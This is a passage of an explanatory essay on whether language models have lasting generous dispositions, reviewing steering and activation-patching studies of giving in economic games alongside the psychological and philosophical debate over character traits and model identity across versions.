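The largest models did somewhat better. The direction matched the human one for 64% of all links, significant or not, in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% in GPT-4o and 82% in Qwen3-235B. Only the figure for Qwen3-235B was clearly above chance.

These results are weaker evidence than they seem, because the team analysed each model separately, comparing 27 runs that differed in the system prompt, the temperature and the random draw. A model's lasting traits are the same in every run, so they can't produce a correlation across runs.

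The team's experiment with personas is more convincing, since it deliberately changed the self-descriptions. Instructions to be agreeable greatly increased the models' self-reported agreeableness but had almost no effect on their sycophancy, which the researchers had expected to rise. Horton and Abels and their colleagues used instructions that had much larger effects on behaviour, perhaps because those instructions named the payoffs the model should care about. A model told to be "agreeable" has to work out what to do. It is also unclear whether the word means the same for a model as for a person, a problem Ye and colleagues call construct equivalence.

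None of the tasks in *The Personality Illusion* measured giving. In people, self-reported help-giving correlates at 0.27 with gifts in the dictator game. To measure the same correlation in models, researchers would need one average self-description and one average gift from each of many models, with reversed questions in both measures. About 105 independent models would give them an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.27.

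## Changing a model's internal features to change its giving

In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang and colleagues made a small language model more or less generous in four different games with one adjustment to its internal activity. When gifts in two games rise and fall together across many models, the correlation doesn't show whether the reason is generosity or just a habit of naming high numbers. An intervention can show that something inside a model affects giving in both games, if gifts in both change when researchers alter only that thing and keep the prompts the same. They still have to find out whether it is generosity, and whether it also determines what the model gives without the intervention.

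### Features, patching and steering

The model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, released by Meta in 2024. Ma (2026) explains in *Computational Basis of Large Language Models' Decision Making in Social Simulation* that this model represents each token as a list of 4,096 numbers. The list passes through 32 layers, which mostly add to it, so much of what a researcher adds at one layer remains in the final list. The model then converts that list into probabilities for the next token.

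Single numbers in the list are hard to interpret, because each helps to represent many things at once. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites the list as a sum of features:

activity ≈ strength₁ × direction₁ + strength₂ × direction₂ + …

Each direction is a fixed list of 4,096 numbers, and the strength is how active that feature is at the moment. The autoencoders in this experiment had 262,144 features per layer. Only a few features are active at a time, and many features respond to something recognizable. The sum is only an approximation, and *Steering LLMs?* (2026) warns that the list of features may be incomplete.

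Suppose a feature has a strength of 5 after the word "generous" and 2 after the word "selfish". In activation patching, the researcher runs the selfish prompt but sets this feature to 5. In steering, the researcher multiplies the difference of 3 by a chosen number α and adds that much of the feature's direction while the model reads some other prompt. Setting α to 1 adds the whole difference, and setting it to −1 subtracts it. Patching requires two matched prompts, whereas steering can be applied to any prompt, including one for a different game.

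### From one word to 2,048 features

Zhang and colleagues began with two dictator-game prompts that differed in one word. The model gave away 49.1% of $100 on average as "a generous decision maker" and 22.1% as "a selfish decision maker". With neither word, it gave 46.4%. The team calculated these averages from the probabilities of the model's ten most likely answers, so they contain no sampling noise. "Generous" added only 2.7 points, while "selfish" took away 24.3, so the contrast between the two prompts mostly reflects what makes this model selfish.

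The researchers then measured how much the model's activity along each feature's direction differed between the two prompts. They repeated this with eight more pairs of prompts that, for example, changed the endowment or replaced "generous" with "prosocial". They kept features that differed strongly and with the same sign in all nine pairs, and selected the 2,048 with the largest average difference, about one in 4,000 of all features.

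The team compared these features' activity on two kinds of test question, and classified 328 as relatively active in multi-step reasoning and 327 as relatively active in quick judgements, such as whether a film review is positive. Patching these 655 features changed giving nearly as much as patching all 2,048. Under the generous prompt, setting the reasoning features to their values under the selfish prompt lowered the average gift by 10.3 points, more than a third of the gap between the two prompts. Patching the quick-judgement features lowered it by 1.0 point, and patching a random set of the same size from the remaining features lowered it by 0.6. The disturbance caused by patching can't explain this difference, so the reasoning features do affect giving.

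It is less clear what the features represent. The researchers labelled them by the words they make more likely, using "self-interest" for features that promote words such as "zero" or "minimal" and "fairness" for those that promote words such as "split" or "equal". Patching these features changed gifts substantially, while patching features linked to emotional words had little effect. However, the fairness words also include "half", "middle" and "50", so some of these features may make the model more likely to choose the midpoint. One of the three reasoning tests consisted of arithmetic problems, so some of the reasoning features may relate to numbers in general.

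### The same direction in other games

The team combined the 655 features into one steering direction and applied it to the dictator prompt that had neither word. Positive steering moved gifts towards an equal split, and negative steering moved them towards zero. They then used the same direction in other games without adjusting it. In the trust game, the average transfer rose from 16.4% of the endowment to 43.2% with α = 1 and fell to 2.8% with α = −1. Contributions to a public good, offers in the ultimatum game and gifts at other prices of giving also rose with positive steering and fell with negative steering.

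In every game the model had to answer with one whole number, and a higher number usually meant more generosity. The table compares the reported effects with two explanations.

| What the number means | If positive steering adds generosity | If it favours higher numbers | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift, offer, contribution or transfer | higher | higher | higher |
| Lowest offer the model would accept | lower or unchanged | higher | higher |
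| Answer to a puzzle | unchanged | higher, unless the model is sure of the answer | almost unchanged |

The second row doesn't fit the generosity explanation well. A generous responder would presumably accept a smaller share, but steering made the model demand a larger one. Zhang and colleagues describe the direction as generous or fairness-oriented, and a strict preference for equal splits would raise both offers and demands. Among people, though, giving and refusing low offers are largely separate tendencies, so this direction doesn't correspond closely to the human cooperative phenotype.

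The puzzles were placebo tests of whether steering changes the model's numerical answers in general. In one, a bat and a ball cost $12 together and the bat costs $10 more than the ball. Steering hardly changed the answers. But each puzzle has one correct answer, and if the model was nearly certain of its answer, steering strong enough to change a gift might have no visible effect.

Two other tasks could provide a better comparison. In one, the model divided $100 between a safe and a risky investment, and in the other, between money today and money in a year. The answers range from 0 to 100, as in the dictator game, but nobody else gains or loses. If steering moved these answers as much as it moved gifts, that would suggest it pulls the model towards certain numbers. The paper plots the steered answers but doesn't state the size or direction of the effects. The team included these tasks because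 people's social preferences may be related to their attitudes to risk and delay, so even a clear effect could have more than one explanation.

### A generous role or a generous default?

Even if the direction represents generosity, it may represent the idea of a generous person rather than the model's own tendency to give. The researchers built it from prompts that assigned the model a role, so steering may have much the same effect as putting the word "generous" back into the prompt. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) argues that training pushes models to act as a human-like character and that they develop general internal representations of abstract concepts. A model with a general concept of generosity could apply it in any game, regardless of how much it gives by default.

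The effect of a description in a prompt can carry over from one game to another in this way. In *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI*, Jackson, Manning and colleagues (2026) gave a model profiles such as "Altruism: 2 out of 5, Risk Aversion: 4 out of 5" and had it play ten roles in economic games. For each person, they selected the profile that best reproduced that person's choices in some of the games. The same profile could also predict the person's choices in a game they had left out. But this doesn't show how generous the model is without a profile.

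Without steering, Llama gave away 46.4% in the dictator game but sent only 16.4% in the trust game, so a direction that affects giving in both games doesn't make the model equally generous in each. Steering along that direction can change both amounts even if the direction isn't the reason the model chose either amount without steering.

The same problem arises when comparing models. Suppose each model's gift is its default for that game plus an amount added by its generosity direction, which is zero unless a prompt or a researcher activates the direction. Steering would then change giving in every game and every model. But without steering, the correlation across models between gifts in different games could still be zero.

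### Other models and other directions

Ma also steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but only in a dictator game. The model played men and women of different ages with $20 to give, and Ma tried to change how much the character's gender affected the gift. Ma calculated the difference in the model's internal activity between female and male characters and removed what it shared with other variables. Ma then kept only the part that pointed along the decision direction, which is the difference in activity between giving $10 and giving nothing. Ma added this part at 61 strengths in each of 31 layers, with 1,000 runs per setting.

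Female characters were significantly more likely than male ones to give something in 315 of the 1,891 settings, and significantly less likely in 5. Changing the strength of the steering barely affected this gap. Ma concludes that steering can substantially change how a variable affects the model's decisions, but the design doesn't test this well. The part of the gender difference that points along the decision direction is just that direction rescaled, and female and male characters received the same push. We would expect this to change how much all of them gave rather than the gap between them.

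The significant results also look like what we would expect if steering had no effect on the gap. Without steering, the gap was 0.21 in log-odds, with a standard error of about 0.19. If that is its true size, about a fifth of repeated experiments would produce a significant gap, nearly always in the same direction. Ma found a significant gap in 17% of settings, so we can't learn much from this experiment about whether a model has a general internal feature that controls its giving.

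The best evidence that changing a model's internal features can change its generosity across games comes from *Persona Vectors in Games* (Sun and Zhang, 2026). The paper derived an altruism direction for Qwen 2.5-7B from 50 moral dilemmas on topics such as volunteering and helping colleagues. Steering the model along this direction raised its average dictator gift from $15 to $55 out of $100. It also raised ultimatum offers and made the model cooperate more often in the prisoner's dilemma. A habit of choosing certain numbers is a less likely explanation here, because the direction didn't come from dictator games, the average gift rose above half, and players in the prisoner's dilemma don't choose a number.

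But strong negative steering made this model give more, not less, in the dictator and ultimatum games. Sun and Zhang suggest that altruism and selfishness may not be opposite ends of one scale. Positive steering also changed what another model wrote more than what it did. In a game about compensating someone for an earlier loss, the model's ratings of its altruism tripled, while its payments rose by only 50%.

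The team also built a direction for expecting altruism from others. It changed the model's predictions about other players more than the altruism direction did, so the two are at least partly separate. The distinction matters in the trust game, where either altruism or expecting it from others could raise the transfer.

With no instruction about altruism, Qwen's internal activity and answers were much like those after it was told to be selfish, whereas Llama's gift was close to what it gave after the word "generous". Qwen's default also varies between studies. The same model gave more than people do in the dictator game run by Wang and colleagues, but here it gave $15, about half of what people give.

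*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, by Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), shows that the same direction can make a model more cooperative in one game and less cooperative in another. Pushing Llama-3-8B along one direction could raise its probability of cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma from 0 to 0.93. In a two-player stag hunt, the same push made the model more likely to hunt hare, the safe choice that lets the other player down. In two other games, it did not reliably control the model's choices.

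Directions can also be hard to reproduce. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos repeated their procedure on new prompts, they got a direction almost perpendicular to the first, and it had little effect in the test where the first had worked. Zhang and colleagues guarded against this by requiring features to behave consistently across nine pairs of prompts, though all nine were for dictator games.

The closest test in a larger model is in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* by Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026). They steered Llama-3.3-70B as the responder in an ultimatum game over 100 tokens, and could shift the offer it accepted half the time between about 30 and 60 tokens. But they counted accepting a low offer as altruism, while the "generous" direction in the smaller Llama made the model demand more. They also didn't use the dictator game or apply their direction to a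 second game, so they didn't test whether the transfer between games replicates.

Similar methods work in more capable models. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. An experiment on giving in a model of that size could build the direction from situations without money or numbers, then test it on games where the generous choice is sometimes the smaller number.

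## What a claim about a disposition requires

A player who gives away half in a dictator game has done one generous thing. To call the player generous is to predict what they would do in other situations, including many that will never arise. Psychologists and philosophers have argued for about a century over whether people are consistent enough to justify such predictions. Many of their arguments also apply to language models, although with a model it is less clear what the prediction is about.

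### The dispute over human traits

In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May studied when schoolchildren were honest and when they cheated. The philosopher John Doris reports in *Character and Consistency* that the children behaved inconsistently even in quite similar situations, and that Hartshorne and May concluded honesty is "a function of the situation" rather than something inside the child. Theodore Newcomb found similar inconsistency among 51 boys at a summer camp. He collected daily records of how extraverted each boy was in 21 situations, and the average correlation between situations was about 0.14. According to Mischel (2004), in *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person*, the result shocked Newcomb and eventually led him to become a social psychologist.

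Walter Mischel's 1968 review of this research found that behaviour in one situation correlated with behaviour in another at no more than about 0.3 to 0.4. Many psychologists read the review as an attack on the idea of personality. Mischel says he meant that researchers had looked for consistency in the wrong place, because they assumed that people with more of a trait would rank higher in every situation. Funder (2009) suggests that the review helped to shift attention from whether a correlation is significant to how large it is. Judged by the size of the correlation, giving is fairly consistent, since the four cooperation decisions in the 2014 study correlated at 0.41 on average.

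Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that single acts are too noisy and that researchers should average over many of them. By the Spearman–Brown formula, an average over all 21 of Newcomb's situations would have a reliability of 0.77. The boys' behaviour in one situation is a poor predictor of their behaviour in the next, but researchers could still rank the boys fairly well by averaging the same records.

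Mischel accepts the arithmetic but objects that averaging throws away useful information. Suppose two people are equally aggressive on average, but one is aggressive towards people he has power over and the other towards people who have power over him. Averaging more observations would not reveal this difference.

To find out whether such patterns last, Mischel, Yuichi Shoda and their colleagues observed children at another summer camp for an average of 167 hours each. *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (Mischel and Shoda, 1995) describes how the team recorded each child's behaviour in five situations: when another child teased or provoked them or approached them in a friendly way, and when an adult praised, warned or punished them. The team measured each child's behaviour relative to the average for that situation, which gave every child an "if this situation, then that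 behaviour" profile. They calculated each profile twice, from separate sets of occasions.

One child was far more verbally aggressive than the others after a warning from an adult, but less aggressive than average when another child was friendly. A second child was most aggressive when other children were friendly. If such differences were only noise, the two versions of a child's profile would not correlate on average. The average correlations were 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for prosocial talk.

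So the person-by-game term in the model near the start is probably not just error. But prosocial talk, the closest of these behaviours to generosity, had the least stable profile. In the three unpleasant situations alone, its correlation was 0.20, which was not significant. The children were also in a programme for behaviour problems. Better evidence for stable patterns of giving comes from the Miami study, in which dictators' gifts, senders' transfers and receivers' returns each needed a separate factor.

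William Fleeson proposes in *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* that a trait is a distribution of behaviour rather than a single level. In his studies, people rated their behaviour several times a day for a few weeks. A typical person's ratings varied more over time than average ratings varied between people, but people's averages in one week correlated at about 0.9 with their averages in another.

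This way of describing a trait suits language models, whose answers come from a probability distribution. However, most people face similar situations from week to week, and Doris argues that this explains much of the regularity in their behaviour. The correlation could be lower among people who changed jobs or moved abroad between the two weeks. A model's average could likewise change if users started sending it different kinds of prompts.

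Some philosophers went further than the psychologists. In 1999, Gilbert Harman argued that there is no evidence for character traits. According to *The Indispensability of Character* (2001), he claimed that a person of good character will do pretty much what anyone else would do in the same situation. His main evidence was Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which most participants were willing to give a stranger what they thought were increasingly severe electric shocks. Harman's *Skepticism about Character Traits* (2009) argues more cautiously that social psychology doesn't disprove the existence of traits, but shows that people often infer them from too little evidence, so we shouldn't treat their existence as obvious.

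Doris (1998), in *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics*, rejects broad traits such as compassion but accepts "local" ones, which are tied to particular situations. A person might help every time in one situation and never in another that looks almost the same. Doris imagines someone leaving a phone booth just as a stranger drops a folder of papers. If whether the caller helps often depends on some small detail of the situation, knowing that the caller is "compassionate" is of little use for predicting what they will do.

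Christian Miller replies that most people have mixed traits, which are neither virtues nor vices because they lead people to behave well in some circumstances and badly in others. Such a trait can be real and lasting without being generosity. Applied to giving, this is close to Doris's view. Both philosophers expect people to have lasting tendencies that fall short of what we usually mean by a virtue. They disagree mainly about how narrow these tendencies are, and we can't determine that from a correlation between two games.

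### What would happen if

Philosophers usually explain a disposition as what something would do under certain conditions. A glass is fragile because it would break if someone dropped it, and it is fragile even if nobody ever does. Similarly, a person who has never met anyone in need may still be generous.

According to Doris, a person who has a trait will show the relevant behaviour with a probability well above chance in situations that call for it. The meaning of "chance" is not obvious for a gift of money. One possible baseline is how much the player hands over when nobody benefits, for example when the experimenter destroys the money. A player who gives $50 to a stranger and also hands over $50 to be destroyed has shown no concern for the stranger.

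Harman doubts that traits cover situations people never face, and prefers to treat them as regularities in what people actually do. On this view, the participants who gave the shocks behaved badly, but it doesn't follow that people who were never in the experiment share their defect, even if they would have done the same. Harman's doubt is more reasonable for people than for language models. A person can face a situation for the first time only once, and the experience may change how they respond to the next one. Researchers can give a model with fixed weights any number of prompts, each in a new conversation, so they can observe much of what they would otherwise have to guess.

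A disposition doesn't always show, because something else can mask it. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, although it won't break when someone drops the box. Doris gives the example of a friendly person who is too shy to act friendly. In a public goods game, a generous person could contribute little because they expect others to free-ride. Blanco and her colleagues' results fit this explanation. Their measure of students' guilt helped to predict whether the students returned another player's cooperation, but not whether they cooperated first, when they had to guess what the other player would do. The evidence is weak, though, because they tested so few students.

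Conversely, something other than generosity can make a player look generous. The responder's veto does this in the ultimatum game, and the prospect of later rounds probably did it for Gemini 3 Flash.

It is easy to excuse a stingy player by saying that their generosity is masked. Doris puts the burden of proof on the person who attributes a trait that never shows. That person can make the claim testable by specifying the mask, since removing it should increase giving. For example, the three models that Abels and colleagues tested seemed altruistic in allocation tasks but selfish in games against a scripted partner. If the script masked their altruism, they should give more when the prompt describes the partner as a person who will keep the money. If they don't, the explanation is probably wrong.

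### Is consistency necessary, and is it enough?

Suppose every member of a group always gives $5 out of $10 to a stranger. All of them are disposed to give, but because they all give the same amount, the correlation between the amounts they give on two occasions can't be calculated. Rank-order consistency is therefore not necessary for a disposition. The same reasoning weakens Harman's 1999 argument. If almost everyone would obey Milgram's experimenter, this doesn't show that people lack dispositions, because they may share a disposition to obey.

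However, behaviour that everyone shares is hard to interpret, because the situation may be causing it. Even most unsociable people are sociable at some gatherings. Doris therefore looks for "diagnostic" situations, in which people's behaviour varies. The dictator game is diagnostic for people, since about a third of them give nothing. If 20 language models all give half in the same game, the prompt may be making any model answer that way, even though the rules don't force an even split on people. Researchers would have to find conditions in which some models stop giving, for example by making gifts more expensive, and then see which models continue.

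Rank-order consistency is not sufficient either, because models that differ only in their tendency to choose high numbers would keep the same order across games.

A player can give the same amount every time without being generous. For example, a program that prints 50 whatever the prompt says has perfect absolute consistency but no generosity. More repetitions don't help, because the program would print 50 every time. We have to change the situation and see whether the answer changes when it should.

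In *Book 4* of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that a generous person's gifts have to suit the recipient and the giver's own means. His account of virtue in general is similar. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Character*, a courageous person feels neither more nor less fear than the situation calls for. A generous player should ignore irrelevant details, such as the wording of the instructions, but consider how much the recipient needs the money, who deserves it and what a gift costs.

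Here are three invented players, each dividing $100 in five versions of a dictator game.

| Version | Fixed program | Responsive player | Erratic player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instructions | $50 | $40 | $40 |
| Same instructions, reworded | $50 | $40 | $75 |
| Recipient can't afford medicine | $50 | $80 | $35 |
| Recipient did the work that earned the $100 | $50 | $90 | $45 |
| Only a tenth of the gift reaches the recipient | $50 | $10 | $60 |
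| Average | $50 | $52 | $51 |
| Standard deviation | $0 | $29 | $15 |

The players' averages are nearly the same, but only the responsive player looks generous, because it ignores the rewording and gives more when the recipient needs or has earned the money. Yet it would rank last on absolute consistency, and the program would rank first. The spread of a player's answers is useful only if we know what caused it, because variation with need counts in favour of a disposition to be generous and variation between rewordings counts against it.

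Which changes in a situation should affect a gift is partly a moral question. Miller (2023) points out that virtue concepts are normative, so a trait has to meet moral standards before it counts as honesty or compassion. People disagree about these standards. For example, some would give to a person in need who had wasted an earlier gift, and others would not. A researcher can avoid most of the disagreement by choosing clear cases, such as swapping the order of two options, which should never affect a gift, or an urgent need, which nearly always should.

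### Matching the claim to the evidence

People often say that a player "is generous" when they mean something narrower. The table lists four claims that need different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| "Gives half here" | many repetitions of the same game under the same conditions | frequent gifts of other amounts |
| "Gives more than others" | the same game with a comparison group, plus a retest | a much lower rank on the retest or when the question is reversed |
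| "Is generous in general" | several games, wordings, costs and levels of need | giving only when there is a veto, an audience or a later round |
| "Will be generous after an update" | tests before and after several earlier updates | large changes in giving after earlier updates |

None of the first three claims implies another. A player who always gives half gives less than the others in a group that gives 60%. If everyone in a group is equally generous, each is generous in general without giving more than the rest. A generous player may give less than half in a particular game because the recipient is already rich.

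The second claim is easy to confuse with a claim about how steady an individual is. Asendorpf (1990), in *The Measurement of Individual Consistency*, warns that psychologists often misread correlations in this way, and proposes a consistency score for each individual whose average over the group equals the correlation. One formula with this property is

individual consistency = 1 − (z₁ − z₂)²/2

where z₁ and z₂ are the individual's scores on the two occasions, in standard deviations from the group average. In group C near the start, the three players gave $4, $5 and $5 and later $5, $5 and $4. Their scores are −1.25, 1 and −1.25, which average −0.50, the same as the correlation. The first player's gift rose by only a dollar, but that was enough to move from the lowest gift to a tie for the highest. So even an individual score of this kind depends on what the rest of the group does.

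For the third claim, testing a player in several games is more informative than repeating one game. In the invented example near the start, the variance in gifts was 4 for general generosity, 3 for a person's leaning in a particular game and 3 for error. If the variation follows bell curves, a player who gives $2 more than average in one game has about a 70% chance of being more generous than average in general. That probability rises to about 77% if the $2 is an average over four rounds of the same game, and to about 92% if it is an average over four different games.

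Meyer and colleagues apply a similar standard to language models. In their view, a psychological profile describes a model only to the extent that it reappears when the items, framings or tasks change. This standard suits the third claim but is too strict for the first. A model that always gives half in response to one prompt has a narrow disposition, and a company using that prompt may not need to know anything more.

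The fourth claim also covers future versions of the model. Even a complete account of what one version would do in every situation can't establish what the next version will do, because the company may train it differently. The evidence has to come from earlier updates. In the ten pairs of versions from Affonso's data, the cooperation rate typically changed by 19 percentage points, so if a model cooperates 70% of the time, the next version could easily cooperate only about half the time.

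### What behaviour leaves open

Someone might have selfish reasons for meeting the first three standards. Miller notes that, on many views, compassion requires altruistic motives as well as helpful behaviour. Aristotle makes a related point about honesty, that people speak and act according to their character unless they have an ulterior motive.

Experiments can rule out particular motives if those motives would lead to different behaviour. A player who gives to impress an observer should give less when nobody can find out, and one who hopes for a favour in return should give less when the game ends after one round. But someone who gives anonymously in a single round may still be doing so to feel like a good person, and looking at gifts can't separate two motives that lead to the same gifts in every situation.

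Asking for reasons may help. Doris expects people who hold a value to mention related considerations when asked about what they did. This test is less informative for language models, because they can produce a suitable justification for almost any choice. A model may also have learned to give because training rewarded answers that sounded generous. People often learn generosity from praise too, so this origin doesn't by itself show that a model's giving is selfish or fake. But a model trained this way may give only in situations that resemble its training, which further games can test.

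It is also unclear whether a language model has motives, but the claims in the table don't depend on the answer. A company that wants an assistant to divide money fairly can rely on a well-tested prediction even if nothing inside the model amounts to caring about anyone. But such a prediction would not be enough to justify calling the model compassionate.

### What has a model's disposition?

With a person, it is usually obvious who has the disposition, but a claim that a model is generous could be about its weights, the assistant character it plays, a single conversation or the whole product line.

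The weights are the easiest to identify, because they stay the same between conversations. But the same weights can play very differently under different prompts, as Llama-3.1-8B did when the prompt called it selfish instead of generous. A claim that the weights are generous is ambiguous unless it mentions the prompt.

We can avoid some of this ambiguity by attributing generosity to the assistant, the human-like character that, according to Anthropic, training pushes models to play. The model's behaviour as a selfish decision maker then doesn't count against the assistant's generosity, just as an actor who plays a miser isn't necessarily miserly. The analogy is imperfect because an actor has a life outside the play, while the assistant may only be the role that the model plays most often. The character's limits are also hard to define. A system prompt that tells the model to be a cautious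 financial adviser could be giving the assistant a job or replacing it with another character. DeepSeek's long system prompt made four models more generous, and we can describe the results as coming from either four assistants in new circumstances or four new characters.

A single conversation can also develop its own tendencies, because each answer becomes part of the model's input for the next one. These tendencies are more like a person's mood than their character, since they disappear when the conversation ends. Treating each conversation as an individual would make it pointless to measure rank-order consistency, because new conversations with the same model and prompt differ only through random sampling.

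When customers ask whether an assistant is generous, most mean the product line. The company can change the weights, the system prompt or both while keeping the product's name, so a claim about the product line is partly a prediction about what the company will do.

A claim about a disposition is least ambiguous when it refers to a particular set of weights under stated conditions, such as "this version, with this system prompt, gives about half to strangers". We can restate claims about characters and conversations in this form because the weights, the text and the sampling settings determine the probabilities of the answers. It is reasonable to call "the assistant" generous if it remains generous under many different system prompts. If a new system prompt makes it selfish, the claim should specify the prompt under which it was generous.

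Wang and colleagues, who compared how stable personality scores are in models and in people, are more sceptical. They call models' traits "distributed" and driven by input, in contrast to people's fixed traits. But any disposition is a tendency to respond to certain inputs in certain ways. The children at the second summer camp had lasting profiles because they reacted differently to teasing and to praise. Depending on input counts against a trait only when the input shouldn't matter, as when a new wording changes a personality score. Wang and colleagues did find this problem in models, and it supports their scepticism better than the contrast between input-driven and fixed traits does.

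### Is a new version the same individual?

If a new version of a model gives less than the old one, we can say either that one individual has become less generous or that two individuals differ. The first description has some support. People can change a great deal and remain the same person, and the medical students whose agreeableness rose over six years were still the same people. A company can make a new version by training the old weights further, which keeps much of what the old version learned. It may also want to preserve the assistant's character. Meyer and colleagues note that developers deliberately shape how their models behave and publish detailed descriptions of the values and personality they intend. And if the new version takes over the old one's name, users and tasks, it plays the same part in people's lives.

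If a company trains a new version of a model from scratch, the new version inherits nothing directly from the old weights, and any resemblance comes from similar data, methods and goals. If the old version is still available, researchers can test both on the same day, which they can't do with a person at 20 and at 40. A company can also train two different successors from the same weights. The successors are distinct individuals, so they can't both be the same individual as the original.

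The argument from two successors can also be made about people, using philosophers' imaginary cases of a person who splits in two, so it doesn't show that ordinary updates create new individuals. The case for calling two versions the same individual is strongest when a company trains the old weights a little further and withdraws the old version, and weakest when separately trained models share only a name. Outsiders often can't tell how a company made a new version, so it is safer to treat versions as different individuals and report the name they share.

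The correlation of 0.54 between older and newer versions could show that individuals partly keep their ranks over time or that relatives resemble each other. Either way, the best guess for how much the next version will give is the same, and so is its uncertainty.
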